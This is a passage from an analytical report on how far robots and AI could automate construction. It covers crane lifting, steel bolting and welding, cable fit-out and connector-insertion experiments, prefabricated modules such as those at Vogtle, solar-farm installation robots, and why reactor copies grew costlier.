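A load hanging from a 30-metre cable takes about 11 seconds to swing back and forth. The operator can reduce the swing by moving the crane, but wind keeps disturbing the load and can also turn it. Workers therefore steady the load with ropes and guide the last part of its descent by hand.

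Shimizu's automated hoists avoided most of this by running on rails under a roof, with steel joints that slotted together. An ordinary outdoor crane is harder to automate. *Autonomous Block Assembly for Boom Cranes with Passive Joint Dynamics* (2026), which describes a laboratory-scale crane for placing concrete blocks, argues that robust automation has to combine live vision, planning around obstacles and control of the swing. It says nobody had yet combined all three in one system for assembling prefabricated parts with boom cranes. Forestry cranes load logs automatically with high success rates, but a log can land several centimetres off without harm.

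AGI should help most with the crane operator's work. *Learning-based safety lifting monitoring system for cranes on construction sites* (2025) reports that skilled operators still handle heavy prefabricated modules. It also cites research in which the operator's view was the most important factor in tower-crane accidents. An AGI controller with cameras around the site could see the load from every side.

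The worker who guides the load into place is harder to replace. In *HOIST*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to push a hanging load into position. They began with 50 demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot with a virtual-reality headset, then used the results of 30 attempts by the robot to improve its aim. On the real robot, this reduced the final error, summed over the two horizontal directions, from 9.3 centimetres with demonstrations alone to 6.4 centimetres.

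But the load's rotation error doubled, from 14.5 to 28.9 degrees. If a six-metre beam were that far out, each end would be about 1.5 metres from its target. The 19.9-centimetre reduction in the paper's abstract matches a simulated test, not the real one. In simulation, a human expert driving the robot left an error of 7.4 centimetres, compared with the trained robot's 6.3. This suggests better intelligence alone may not be enough, and the robot also needs a better way to hold or steer the load.

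Once the holes line up, a worker pushes in the bolt, fits a washer and nut, and tightens the joint to the right tension. A robot has to reach both sides of the steel or use a fastener it can tighten from one side. It also has to notice a damaged thread or a hole slightly out of line. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) concludes that autonomous systems remain limited in speed, accuracy and reliability, and adapt poorly to unstructured places. But the same paper cites a study in which 67.6% of participants made a mistake when tightening five bolts in sequence, so a robot that records every bolt could be valuable even if it were slow.

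In the South Korean test building, a robot bolted a frame with specially made joints at about the speed of a human crew. Shimizu developed robots for welding and bolting. The Star's *Construction robots weld bolt lift to beat worker shortage* (2018) reports that the company planned to run them only on night shifts, when no workers would be nearby, because of safety and regulatory concerns.

Welding is further along. In 2024 Kajima tried a robot on large steel columns at a building site in Yokohama. The robot moves along tracks around the column, measures the gap, chooses the welding settings and swaps tools to remove the slag between passes. DECN's *Kajima Develops Fully Automated Welding Robot for Large Steel Columns* (2024) reports that the welds matched or exceeded those of skilled workers in ultrasonic and visual checks. One operator can supervise several robots remotely. The tracks must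 first be fitted around each column, probably by hand.

Better joints can remove much of the bolting. In the intermeshed steel connection, precisely cut tabs guide two members into line, and a few bolts then secure them. Rahman, Adebayo and colleagues (2025), in *ISC-Perception*, trained software to find the joint's parts in images, as a first step towards robotic assembly. They tested it on a bench rather than a building site, and the joint is not yet widely used. They put the labour of making connections at up to 25% of the cost of erecting a steel frame. Even a joint that needed no labour to connect would therefore leave at least three-quarters of that cost, unless it also shortened the crane work.

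Some self-aligning joints are already on the market. With one from the US company ConXtech, a crane lowers the beam into a collar around the column, and the collar holds the beam while workers bolt it. US standards accept a version of this joint for earthquake-resistant frames, but only for certain sizes of column and beam. A new joint needs expensive tests to get that approval, because an earthquake bends the connections back and forth. Builders who repeat one design can spread the cost of testing over many sites.

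### Walls and roof

Builders can cast the walls of a plain shed flat on its floor, then tip them up. This replaces tall formwork with low edge forms and puts the reinforcing bars where a tying robot could reach them. Workers still attach the lifting gear, brace each panel and connect it to the floor and roof. The panels need space on the slab and a crane strong enough to lift them, so the method mainly suits low buildings. In the 1971 San Fernando earthquake in California, some roofs pulled away from walls of this kind, and later codes required stronger connections.

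Factories can also cast columns, beams and floor units. Precast parts accounted for most of the labour that Obayashi saved with Big Canopy, but they need sound joints. Many factory buildings made of precast concrete failed in the 2012 Emilia earthquakes in northern Italy, often because their beams rested on columns and were held mainly by friction. Stronger joints need bolts, grout or fresh concrete, so some handwork remains at every joint.

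Cheap robots could make prefabrication less attractive. Vernon (2023), in *How to Build a House in One Day*, argues that high wages have pushed builders towards specialised components and detailed plans, which are expensive to change when something goes wrong. A large robot crew could return to simple materials such as sand, cement, bars and pipe, and adjust the work as it went. The point about costs is reasonable, but it assumes robots with good motor skills. Early robots would benefit more from parts that are easy to handle, and builders could change methods as the robots improved.

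Metal wall panels and roof sheets are lighter than concrete, but they catch the wind. A crane or suction lifter raises them, and workers in boom lifts line them up and screw them down. On the roof, powered tools can crawl along a metal seam and fold it shut, or weld overlapping plastic sheets with hot air. A worker sets up each run and seals the corners and pipe openings by hand. A boom lift with robot arms might do this, but it would have to work accurately from a swaying platform.

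Shimizu has tested robotic painting on a large site, according to DECN's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI*. At its Torch Tower site, a humanoid robot with a camera patrols set routes at one metre a second. The patrols are useful for inspection, but they give little evidence that the robot could hang a wall panel.

### How close each task is to running without people

The grades below are this report's own judgement.

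- **Routine** means that contractors use the machine on ordinary paid work and it can do the main operation without an operator. People may still load it, set it up or stand by.
- **Trials** covers test buildings, experimental systems and small numbers of documented jobs.
- **Not shown** means that there is no known site result without an operator, though someone may have tried it without publishing.

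| Task | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driving light piles up to 20 feet | Routine | Built's robot drives posts on solar farms while an attendant supplies them |
| Driving or drilling large building piles | Not shown | Operators run the rigs, and crews join and trim the piles |
| Trenching in open, mapped ground | Routine | Black & Veatch moved from short tests to a whole project, according to Cadalyst |
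| Trenching among unmapped services | Not shown | Built Robotics recommends new sites or mapped utilities |
| Bedding and joining buried pipe | Not shown | Fusion machines control the heating and pressing, but people load, align and inspect |
| Laying and joining buried cable | Not shown | Ploughs lay cable with a driver, and electricians join it |
| Setting formwork | Trials | Robots raised forms on Obayashi's dam, where the blocks repeated |
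| Making standard mats and cages of bars | Routine | Machines make simple ones, but Pratt found only 20% of Hinkley's steel suitable |
| Placing bars on a flat deck | Trials | IronBOT worked on the Orlando bridge |
| Tying bars on a flat, open deck | Routine | TyBot has worked on more than 65 projects, though TxDOT describes joystick control |
| Tying bars in walls, columns and crowded foundations | Not shown | Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data |
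| Pouring concrete | Not shown | People steer the pump boom and hose, and the cranes on Obayashi's dam were remotely controlled |
| Levelling and smoothing floors | Trials | Japanese and Chinese firms have used robots, but most laser screeds have an operator |
| Drilling anchor holes in floors | Trials | August Robotics' machines have worked at data-centre sites, with no published output |
| Lifting and positioning steel | Trials | Shimizu's hoists did it under a roof with special joints, but outdoor cranes have only reached the laboratory stage |
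| Bolting steel | Trials | A robot bolted special joints in the South Korean test building |
| Welding steel columns | Trials | Kajima's robot welded columns in Yokohama |
| Lifting wall panels into place | Trials | Shimizu's automated system placed factory-made panels |
| Fastening walls and sealing roofs | Not shown | Powered tools do long seams, but workers set them up and finish the details |

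## Installing pipes, cables and equipment inside

Inside the shell, the work changes from a few large operations to thousands of small ones. A crew might hang a pipe, fix a bracket, pull a cable and level a motor in one shift, and each job is a little different. Vehicles can't reach most of the work. People stand on ladders or crawl behind equipment that another crew has just installed, and they often can't see what their hands are doing. Fit-out has all of these difficulties at once, while earlier stages have only some of them.

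### One cable, from the drum to the terminal

The power cable for a large pump is a typical job. Electricians thread a rope through the tray or conduit, tie it to the cable and pull with a winch. At each bend the cable presses against the inside of the curve, and friction multiplies the tension:

*tension after the bend = tension before × e^(friction × angle)*

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a quarter-turn bend (1.57 radians) in the conduit multiplies the cable's tension by 1.6. Four such bends, the most that the US electrical code allows between pulling points, multiply it by 6.6. Too much tension stretches the copper or damages the insulation, but a winch with a force gauge can stay within the limit. Workers on a cable pull mostly feed the cable off its drum, lubricate it and free it when it snags.

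Next they lay the cable in its tray, tie it down and lead it into the pump's control cabinet. A thick three-core copper cable can weigh ten kilograms a metre, and it springs back when bent. A robot has to hold it in at least two places and predict how the cable between those points will move.

The electrician then cuts back the outer jacket without nicking the copper and presses a metal lug onto each core. Tools already supply most of the skill for these two steps. Bolting the cores to their terminals is the hardest step. The electrician has to bend each stiff core into place, start a bolt without crossing the thread and tighten it, much of it by feel because arms and tools block the view. The electrician then tests the insulation and the circuit with instruments. Taking the readings is easy, but a bad one may mean undoing the connection and starting again.

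Most of the difficulty for a machine therefore lies in controlling the cable and connecting it inside the cabinet, as Binder expects. He is less worried about force, pointing out that a robot could clamp itself to the structure or to a weighted trolley. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free.

### How much touch does the work need?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack the sense of touch that human skill depends on. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, and his companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and factory robots. Several firms now train humanoids on video of people using their hands. Brooks objects that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them in forms that preserve what people need to perceive.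 Nobody has a comparable way to record or replay touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and video doesn't record what they detect.

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory, which show a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it. This takes her seven seconds normally, but four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised, because she fumbles repeatedly. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to defend them to investors who prefer humanoids.

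Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but thinks most industrial work doesn't need a hand that good. People with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers moved by a cable, farm, weld and work in construction. People with permanently numb hands learn to guide them by eye. A robot also doesn't need to grip a tool as a person does, because engineers can mount the tool directly on the arm. Automatic screwdriving stations, for example, detect a crossed thread from the change in torque.

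The match films support both Brooks and Binder. The woman was much slower without feeling in her fingertips, but she still lit the match in about 28 seconds. Brooks has a good case that robots trained only on video will be clumsy, since video leaves out information that people use. That doesn't mean a robot needs a human sense of touch to finish the job. Binder's examples show that an intelligent operator can do skilled work with crude hands, but not that one could do all of an electrician's work at a useful speed. Someone wearing a prosthetic hook can usually see the task, and also feels some of the load through the shoulder harness that works the hook. A tool mounted on an arm can tighten a bolt but doesn't help find one behind a pipe.

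Radiation kept people out of the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion machine in England, so operators maintained it with Mascot, a two-armed manipulator on a long boom. Its controls push back on the operator's hands when the robot touches something, which helps the operator notice misaligned dowels and bolts, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The controls convey force but not the fine touch of a fingertip.

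Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?*, used video to time the installation of 50 wall tiles. The operator brought each tile, weighing about 10 kilograms, to within two centimetres of its place, lined it up and seated it using a central pin. The operator then picked up a bolt-driving tool, ran in two dowels and two bolts, and tightened all four to a set torque. Corrections and repeated attempts took 30% of the total time, and small misalignments caused most of them. The longest delay lasted 28 minutes because the operator was slow to work out that the mounting point needed only a slight adjustment.

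Two grippers with force feedback were therefore good enough for precise work in a cramped vessel. Much of the lost time went on diagnosis, where AGI should help, and Boessenkool and colleagues calculate that more consistent operation could have cut the total time by up to 41%. But JET's engineers had designed the tiles for remote handling, with alignment features and special grips. The work also took so much skill that an operator could need two years of experience to reach expert level.

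### Robots and connectors in 2026

AI can now control a robot arm well enough to do some of this work without any robot training. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra camera images, force readings and written instructions, and asked it to plug in 15 types of connector. It succeeded in 136 of 150 attempts. It never failed with larger, looser plugs such as mains leads, but succeeded in only seven of ten attempts with Micro USB. In another test, on a real computer with different lighting and socket positions, it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts.

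The model was too slow to control the force, so a faster controller limited it between the model's decisions. In simulation, removing that controller and its force limit cut successful insertions from eight out of ten to none. When the model was instead denied the force readings, seven out of ten insertions still succeeded, but all seven depended on a hard final push, which could bend a pin in a real cabinet. Most of the earlier successes had come from gentle realignment.

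These results support Binder on one point. The main arm had touch sensors on its fingers, but a second arm without them inserted its connector in all ten attempts, using forces estimated from its joints. In every insertion trial, though, the plug started in the gripper and the camera could see the socket. The robot did not have to find a loose cable end or reach behind a cabinet. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated test for robots that handle cables, explains that a trailing wire also makes the job harder because it drags on the plug and changes shape under its own weight.

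Slowness may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. The average successful insertion took 378 seconds, about 90% of which went to the model's observation and reasoning. At that speed, ten arms working round the clock would take about six weeks to make 100,000 connections, roughly the number needed for the tools in a chip fab. At the same success rate, however, more than 9,000 would fail. These figures are only illustrative, because many of a fab's connections are pipes and ducts rather than plugs.

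Small failure rates add up when many connections all have to work. *GaP* (2026) reports a system that took about 30 seconds to insert a USB-C cable and succeeded in 121 of 130 trials. When it had to plug into seven ports in ascending order, it made 32 of 35 insertions but completed only two of the five full sequences. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), a robot trained on about an hour of human demonstrations averaged a 92.8% success rate across five connectors. The paper describes rates near 100% as a requirement for industrial automation.

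A robot can retry a failed connection only if it detects the failure. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes two cases in which a robot at a motor factory in Pohang, South Korea, did not. Each time, a cable caught on the edge of a hole, bent and suddenly snapped in. The vibration briefly pushed it all the way in, which triggered the success detector, but the cable then settled half-inserted. A later electrical test or a gentle tug would probably have caught this. Binder's claim that occasional errors are tolerable if the AI notices them therefore depends on good checks as well as good judgement.

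The closest of these tests to real maintenance work used a model of a data-centre switch. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to unplug a fibre-optic cable, clean its end and put it back. The best system scored 76%, but that is the share of all grasp and insertion attempts that succeeded. The paper's other figures imply that the system finished the whole job 54% to 65% of the time. Every other port was empty, because the gripper was too clumsy to work among neighbouring cables. The system also failed when someone removed a red block from the background. A more general AI should cope with a missing block, but it would still need a slimmer gripper for a crowded switch.

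Touch sensing is improving as well. *Touch2Insert* (Yajima, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used a touch sensor to reconstruct the shapes of plug and socket from a single contact. With this method, a real robot inserted three connectors with an average success rate of 86.7%, without training on the task. That is promising for sockets that a camera can't see. But none of these systems ran a cable through a tray, stripped it or bolted it to a terminal.

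### Changing the plant instead of copying the worker

Many of these problems exist because engineers designed the equipment for human hands. In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler argues that humanoids are a poor fit for advanced manufacturing for the same reason. They are costly, clumsy and slow, and make sense mainly for filling vacant jobs that were designed for people. Drexler would break production into simple motions and give each one its own machine. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions, and a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. A chain of 1,000 such devices would then produce 1,000 times as much per dollar of equipment as the robots would.

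The calculation depends on volume. On the same figures, the chain costs as much as ten robots, which would make no sense for connecting one pump. Drexler accepts that assembling unique equipment calls for human-like adaptability, but considers this unimportant because such work is rare. That is reasonable for a factory that runs for decades, but less convincing for an economy that keeps building new factories and so is always installing equipment. His suggestion to use AI to design products together with the machines that handle them is more useful for fit-out.

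For decades, the offshore industry has used *machine-mateable fittings*, connectors shaped so that a simple machine can align and join them. Remotely operated vehicles use them to join power and data cables on the seabed, in poor visibility and strong currents. *Subsea connector*, a patent text, describes a plug with a rounded nose that guides it roughly into place and a raised key that slides into a slot to turn it to the right angle. MacArtney's *Gross Alignment Funnel / Enhanced Latch Indicator (GAF/ELI)* has a funnel for plugs that approach at a bad angle and an indicator that shows the operator when the two halves have locked. Some connectors are mounted on a two-part plate whose halves join in one push. TE Connectivity's *SEACON Electrical Wet-Mate Connectors* lists models qualified to a depth of 4,000 metres.

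These suppliers' descriptions show that a well-shaped connector can replace much of the dexterity a robot would otherwise need, but they don't include how often a connection fails. If a plug two centimetres wide enters a funnel ten centimetres wide, the robot can miss the centre by four centimetres and still succeed. A connector for a dry factory could be cheaper, since it doesn't have to keep out seawater. It would still take up more space than a plain terminal, and each extra joint is another place for a fault or leak. Designers would probably use such fittings only where they save the most awkward work.

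Data-centre equipment shows how much redesign can speed up assembly. The trays of Nvidia's earlier AI servers were full of cables and hoses, and a person took about two and a half hours to assemble one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports the company's statement that robots assemble the tray for its new Vera Rubin servers within five minutes. StorageReview gives the old time as about 100 minutes and says assembly is now 18 times faster. Little of the saving required more dexterous robots, because Nvidia replaced the internal cable connections with a circuit board and the tray plugs into the rack when someone slides it in.

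Each rack still has a prefabricated spine containing more than two miles of thin copper wire, and each tray still has external coolant connections. Nvidia also makes these trays in large numbers inside factories. Tradespeople still install the power cables, pipes and cooling equipment that the surrounding building needs.

The same approach makes repairs easier. A robot can pull out the whole unit, push in a spare and send the old one to a workbench, instead of fixing a part in place. Aircraft maintenance and data centres already work this way. At JET, engineers attached groups of tiles to carriers, so that installing a carrier correctly also aligned its tiles, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Replacement requires spares and a clear path to remove the unit, and older plants may have neither.

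### The mixed record of modules

Prefabricated modules extend this idea to whole sections of a plant. Data-centre builders can order entire power rooms already wired and tested in a factory. Gas companies have built liquefaction plants this way in remote places where site labour is scarce. The Yamal plant in Arctic Russia, which started production in 2017, used large modules shipped from construction yards elsewhere.

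Modular construction moves work to yards without automating it. The yards still employ welders, pipefitters and electricians, but the work is easier there because they have good access and fixed machines nearby. Those conditions matter a great deal for robots, though cable remains difficult. Binder concedes that factories still assemble most wire harnesses, the bundles of cable used in cars and machines, by hand. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but no machine routes a whole harness from end to end.

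The best-documented failure of prefabrication is in nuclear construction. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 around hundreds of modules, the heaviest weighing more than 1,000 tonnes. In 2008 an executive at Southern, the utility group behind two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia, told regulators that in a closed factory "your productivity goes way up", according to Design World. But the module factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had too few welders who met nuclear standards and too few people qualified to train them. Frequent design changes and poor workmanship led to more rework, according to E&E News' *Southern’s path to ‘first’ new reactor filled with pitfalls*.

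In 2013 the owners ordered the factory to stop work. The contractor later decided to inspect and repair the remaining pieces of one large module at Vogtle, ENR reported, which moved factory work back to the building site. Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* cites a US Energy Department finding that modules arrived late, incomplete or both. In some periods, 40% to 80% of components failed their tests. An early plan for the AP1000 allowed 42 months from the first nuclear concrete to commercial operation, according to Spangler and colleagues, but Vogtle's first new unit took more than ten years.

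Modules weren't the only cause. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that builders started before the design was complete, and the two units needed more than 180 licence amendments. *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays*, an American Nuclear Society article, argues that schedulers could have predicted the delay in December 2011, when regulators approved a revised design. China's second series of AP1000-type reactors also uses modules and has reached construction milestones in about half the time the first series took.

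Vogtle shows that prefabrication can save time only if the drawings are finished and the factory is competent, so it is a poor argument against modules in general. On a conventional site, a crew can often trim a pipe to fit, but with modules, dozens of pipes and bolt holes may have to line up at once, and the crane sits idle if they don't. AGI could finish and check the drawings earlier, and robots could relieve the shortage of welders. Builders would still have to measure each module before it left the factory, because correcting one on site requires the skilled work they were using modules to avoid.

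### The work that would remain

Better design would shrink almost every fit-out task, but some of the work in each would still have to be done on site. The right-hand column lists what would probably be hardest for robots.

| Task | How redesign reduces it | What remains on site |
|---|---|---|
| Running cable | Factories wire each module, and open trays leave room for a machine | Long pulls between modules, and cable in existing conduit |
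| Connecting cable | Guided plugs replace bare wires and bolts | High-voltage joints, and terminals in crowded or older cabinets |
| Joining pipe | Factories weld and test whole racks of pipe | Closing joints between modules that don't quite meet |
| Setting machines | A pump and its motor arrive aligned on one base | Fixing the base, and realigning the shafts if connected pipes pull on them |
| Insulating and sealing | Factories cover straight runs | Joints, valves and openings in walls |
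| Commissioning | Factories test modules before shipping | Finding faults in the joined system and replacing parts |

Nobody seems to have measured how much labour the right-hand column represents, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Fit-out trades made up 47% of the craft workers at the peak of the nuclear project in the 2005 study. Suppose modules moved half of their work to factories, and robots did three-quarters of what stayed on site. People would then do:

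*47% × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 6% of the original craft work*

That would be about 95 of the project's 1,600 craft workers. If modules moved only 30% of the work to factories and robots did half of the rest, the share would be about 16%. If modules moved 70% and robots did nine-tenths of the rest, it would be between 1% and 2%. These are shares of the peak workforce, not of hours worked, and they exclude any human labour in the module factories. Most of the people still needed would be electricians and pipefitters, working in bursts when modules arrived and when testing found a fault.

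## What standardised designs save, and what still sets the schedule

Redesigning a plant so that robots can build it takes a lot of engineering, which is worthwhile only if builders use the result many times. A *standardised design* is one set of drawings and parts that builders reuse at many sites with few changes. This repetition has already made robots useful on solar farms. It has worked much less well for reactors, and in the United States later copies of a reactor design usually cost more than the first. Every copy also has to wait for permits, equipment and tests, and extra labour on site does little to shorten those waits.

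### What repetition saves

The simplest saving is on work that builders only have to do once. The Project Production Institute's *Lean Methods in Nuclear Power* applies this to small reactors, where a standard design avoids the cost of designing the power station again for every project and lets factories make its components efficiently. If design and licensing cost $1 billion, they add $1 billion to the price of a single plant but only $100 million to each of ten. The cost of moulds, lifting frames and special grippers can be spread in the same way.

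Crews also get faster with repetition, as Shimizu's did at Nagoya. But people leave, and they forget details if the next project starts years later. A robot's program keeps those details, and its owner can copy it to every machine in the fleet. On a copy of an earlier plant, the robot could start with a working sequence for every lift and joint, and use its cameras to correct for small differences. Robots may therefore gain more from repetition than human crews have, provided the plants are alike.

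Economists combine all these gains in the *learning rate*, the percentage fall in unit cost each time the cumulative number built doubles. If *r* is the rate written as a fraction, then:

*cost of plant n = cost of plant 1 × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)*

The exponent is the number of doublings it takes to get from one plant to *n*. Ten plants take 3.32 doublings. Suppose the first plant costs $10 billion:

- At a learning rate of 6%, the tenth costs 0.94^3.32, or 81%, of the first, which is $8.1 billion.
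- At 20%, it costs 0.80^3.32, or 48%, which is $4.8 billion.

The lower rate is an international planning guideline for advanced reactors and applies only after the first eight gigawatts, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). The higher rate is close to the long-run figure for solar panels.

Small products have an advantage because builders make so many of them. Building ten reactors gives 3.3 doublings, while installing 190,000 panels on a single solar farm gives more than 17. But the formula only describes a trend, and the rate in one industry poorly predicts the rate in another.

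### Solar farms

Bellefield, a solar and battery complex in California, has hosted one of the largest tests of panel-installing robots. Its owner, the US power company AES, developed a robot called Maximo that unpacks each panel, places it on the rack and attaches it. By March 2026 these robots had installed 100 megawatts of panels there. PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that each machine placed more than one panel a minute. Crews using the robots installed up to 24 panels per person per shift hour, nearly double the usual rate for traditional methods in the region.

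The robots still needed crews. Robotics & Automation News describes four robots working alongside skilled union technicians. *Transforming solar farms* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that a tractor had to tow each robot and that the four together placed about 1,900 panels a day, or one megawatt. At 24 panels an hour per person, installing that many in a ten-hour shift would take eight people, or two per robot. AES's guide to an earlier version also gives a crew of two, one to drive and one to run the machine. The guide describes site preparation as nearly identical to that for manual installation, so the doubling applies to one stage of the job.

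Repetition helped improve the robot. The company changed the technology four times during the project and recorded 180,000 installations. Its chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, told PV Tech that adapting to a different panel could once have taken years of development, and that these data now make it much easier to repeat a success on the next project. He also said that the robots reach full output within weeks, compared with two to three months for ordinary crews. These are a seller's claims, but they fit the argument that improvements in software carry over to later projects.

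Hegeman advises contractors to start with one robot supplier, because every new machine changes how they plan, buy materials and move them around the site. He says starting with ten suppliers at once would be impossible. This need to start small could delay automating a whole solar farm, even after somebody sells a good robot for each task.

Robots that drive the steel posts have a longer commercial record, but their makers' figures need careful reading. When Built Robotics launched its machine, it estimated that a two-person crew could install 300 piles a day, against about 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023). In ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*, Built's chief executive reports 2.5 times the weekly output on some projects from running 24 hours a day. If the conventional crew worked a 60-hour week, the robot had 2.8 times as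 many hours, so it would have been slightly slower per hour. The extra hours still help, especially when piling has fallen behind and other crews are waiting.

A newer machine from Xpanner finds each pile's position by satellite, drives the pile and records its depth and angle while an operator supervises by remote control. EcoPortal's *Un robot automatiza una de las tareas más repetitivas* (2026) notes that the advertised 45% speed gain is over Xpanner's previous model, not traditional methods.

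Designers can also change the solar farm to suit the robots. Built's chief executive told ENR that people can handle piles of up to about 500 pounds, while the robot could manage 800, which might allow a more efficient foundation. Charge Robotics brings a portable factory to the site. According to MIT News, its assembly line joins racks, brackets and panels into 40-foot sections weighing about 800 pounds, which a robotic vehicle carries into place. This automates all the mechanical installation except the piles. Terabase's Terafab is a similar system, and the US Department of Energy's *Putting Solar Energy Installation on Autopilot* credits it with halving the time to install panels and their moving racks. When PV Tech published *Terabase completes testing of Terafab V2, technology ‘ready’ for commercial sales*, Terabase had used Terafab on five projects, but its delivery vehicles were not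 yet fully autonomous.

Faster installation saves relatively little money because most of the cost of solar electricity lies elsewhere, in items such as the panels, racks and grid connection. ARENA, Australia's renewable energy agency, is supporting a trial of robots from Luminous Robotics that aims to make installation 3.5 times as efficient and cut the cost of the electricity by up to 6.2%. Luminous says its robots beat their target rate at a 250-megawatt solar farm where conventional crews also worked, according to PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie’s 250MW solar project in Australia*. Where builders are scarce, the labour saved may matter more than the money.

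### Why copies of reactors grew dearer

Unlike a solar farm, a reactor is large and complicated, and even a big programme builds only a few dozen. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied 107 US plants and found a learning rate of −115%, which means that each doubling of installed capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. A changing mix of reactors could have hidden some learning, so they also analysed each of the four standard designs with more than eight gigawatts installed. Costs rose in all four, and the first plant was the cheapest of its kind in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

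*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares France with the United States. France built fewer reactor designs, and one state-owned utility, EDF, managed all the projects. French costs per unit of capacity more than doubled between reactors finished in 1980 and those finished in 2000. US costs rose about 14-fold between a reactor finished in 1972 and one finished in 1989.

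Despite these rising costs, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found some learning from experience. They divided each builder's experience by reactor model and by architect-engineer, the firm that supervises construction and coordinates the contractors. Costs fell significantly only when the same firm built the same model again. Experience with other models was associated with longer construction times, and a build that took 10% longer cost about 20% more.

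The 12.4% saving they give for a second unit seems too high. It is based on their estimate that 1% more experience lowers the cost by 0.124%, which works out at about 8% for each doubling of experience. At that rate the tenth reactor would cost three-quarters as much as the first.

French costs rose anyway because other changes outweighed the savings from learning. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) blame a move to larger and more complex designs. In *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors?*, Berthélemy calculates that, after allowing for reactor size and the benefits of building in series, the underlying French cost trend was steeper than in the published figures. So standardisation probably did save money, but other factors were pushing costs up faster.

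In the United States, plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, and regulators changed the rules during construction. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives the example of a 1971 court decision that affected 88 reactors already in permitting, construction or licensing. The decision led to new requirements, including changes to existing work.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than direct ones such as concrete and steel. They also cite research in which craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, the work area was crowded, or another crew was in the way. If that is right, perfect coordination could in principle have quadrupled their output without any robots.

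This is better evidence for what AGI could save than for what robots could save. Engineering, purchasing and scheduling are mostly desk work, and AI that did them well would remove many causes of idle time. It couldn't stop a regulator from changing the rules halfway through a project, but it could redraw the plans faster when that happened.

Robots would have offset only part of the later cost increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor, and found that automation and better site management could cut its 2017 cost by 34%. The automation equipment would account for about 6% of the building's cost. Even with these savings, the building would cost 30% more than its 1976 equivalent, largely because the newer design uses much more material, and every plant built to that design would need the same extra material.

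Evidence from other countries is less discouraging. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that earlier studies, mostly of the United States and France, covered less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel had cost data for only those two countries but collected construction times for six. The last column of the table shows how similar the reactors under construction in a country at one time were. A score of 1 means they were all the same model, and two models in equal numbers would score 0.5.

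| Country | Average construction time, years | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| South Korea | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| France | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 9.3 | 0.15 |

After allowing for other differences, they found that countries building a less varied mix finished sooner. But much else matters too. In the table, Japan was the fastest with a fairly mixed programme, and Britain was slow despite having the highest score.

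According to Liu and colleagues, South Korea's costs fell after it imported proven reactors and gradually made more of the parts itself. China later did the same. Its construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. It typically builds a reactor in five to six years, about half as long as France or the United States takes. Liu and colleagues mainly credit domestic parts, some of which cost half as much as imports, along with steady regulation and cheap state finance.

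China's record shows that costs don't have to rise as more reactors are built, but it is weaker evidence that repetition lowers them. The large early drop came mainly from replacing imports. If costs then stayed level while China built dozens more reactors, the learning rate over that period was close to zero. The costs are also hard to check, because Eash-Gates and colleagues found few independently verified figures for China, Japan or South Korea.

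Building times are easier to verify. NucNet reports that Sanao-1, a reactor of China's standard Hualong One design, entered commercial operation 64 months after its first concrete was poured. At Zhaoyuan, which uses the same design, the builders expect each unit to start generating 50 to 60 months after construction starts, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction under way of second Zhaoyuan unit*.

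Binder expects AI to redesign machines quickly, but an AI that could improve a reactor every month would have to leave most of the improvements for the next series, because each change means new drawings, new parts and another safety review. Maximo, by contrast, could change four times in one project because a new version of a robot needs no new licence and leaves the solar farm the same. Innovation may not make reactors cheaper, either. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that reactors became more expensive as a country's stock of nuclear patents grew, probably because most of the innovation was aimed at safety.

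### Chip fabs and data centres

Chipmakers copy their factories more strictly than almost any other industry. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel reproduces the equipment, settings and services of a working factory in the next one, and engineers need approval for any change. The policy is mainly meant to ensure that the new factory produces the same proportion of good chips from the start, but it also gives installers a plan that has already worked.

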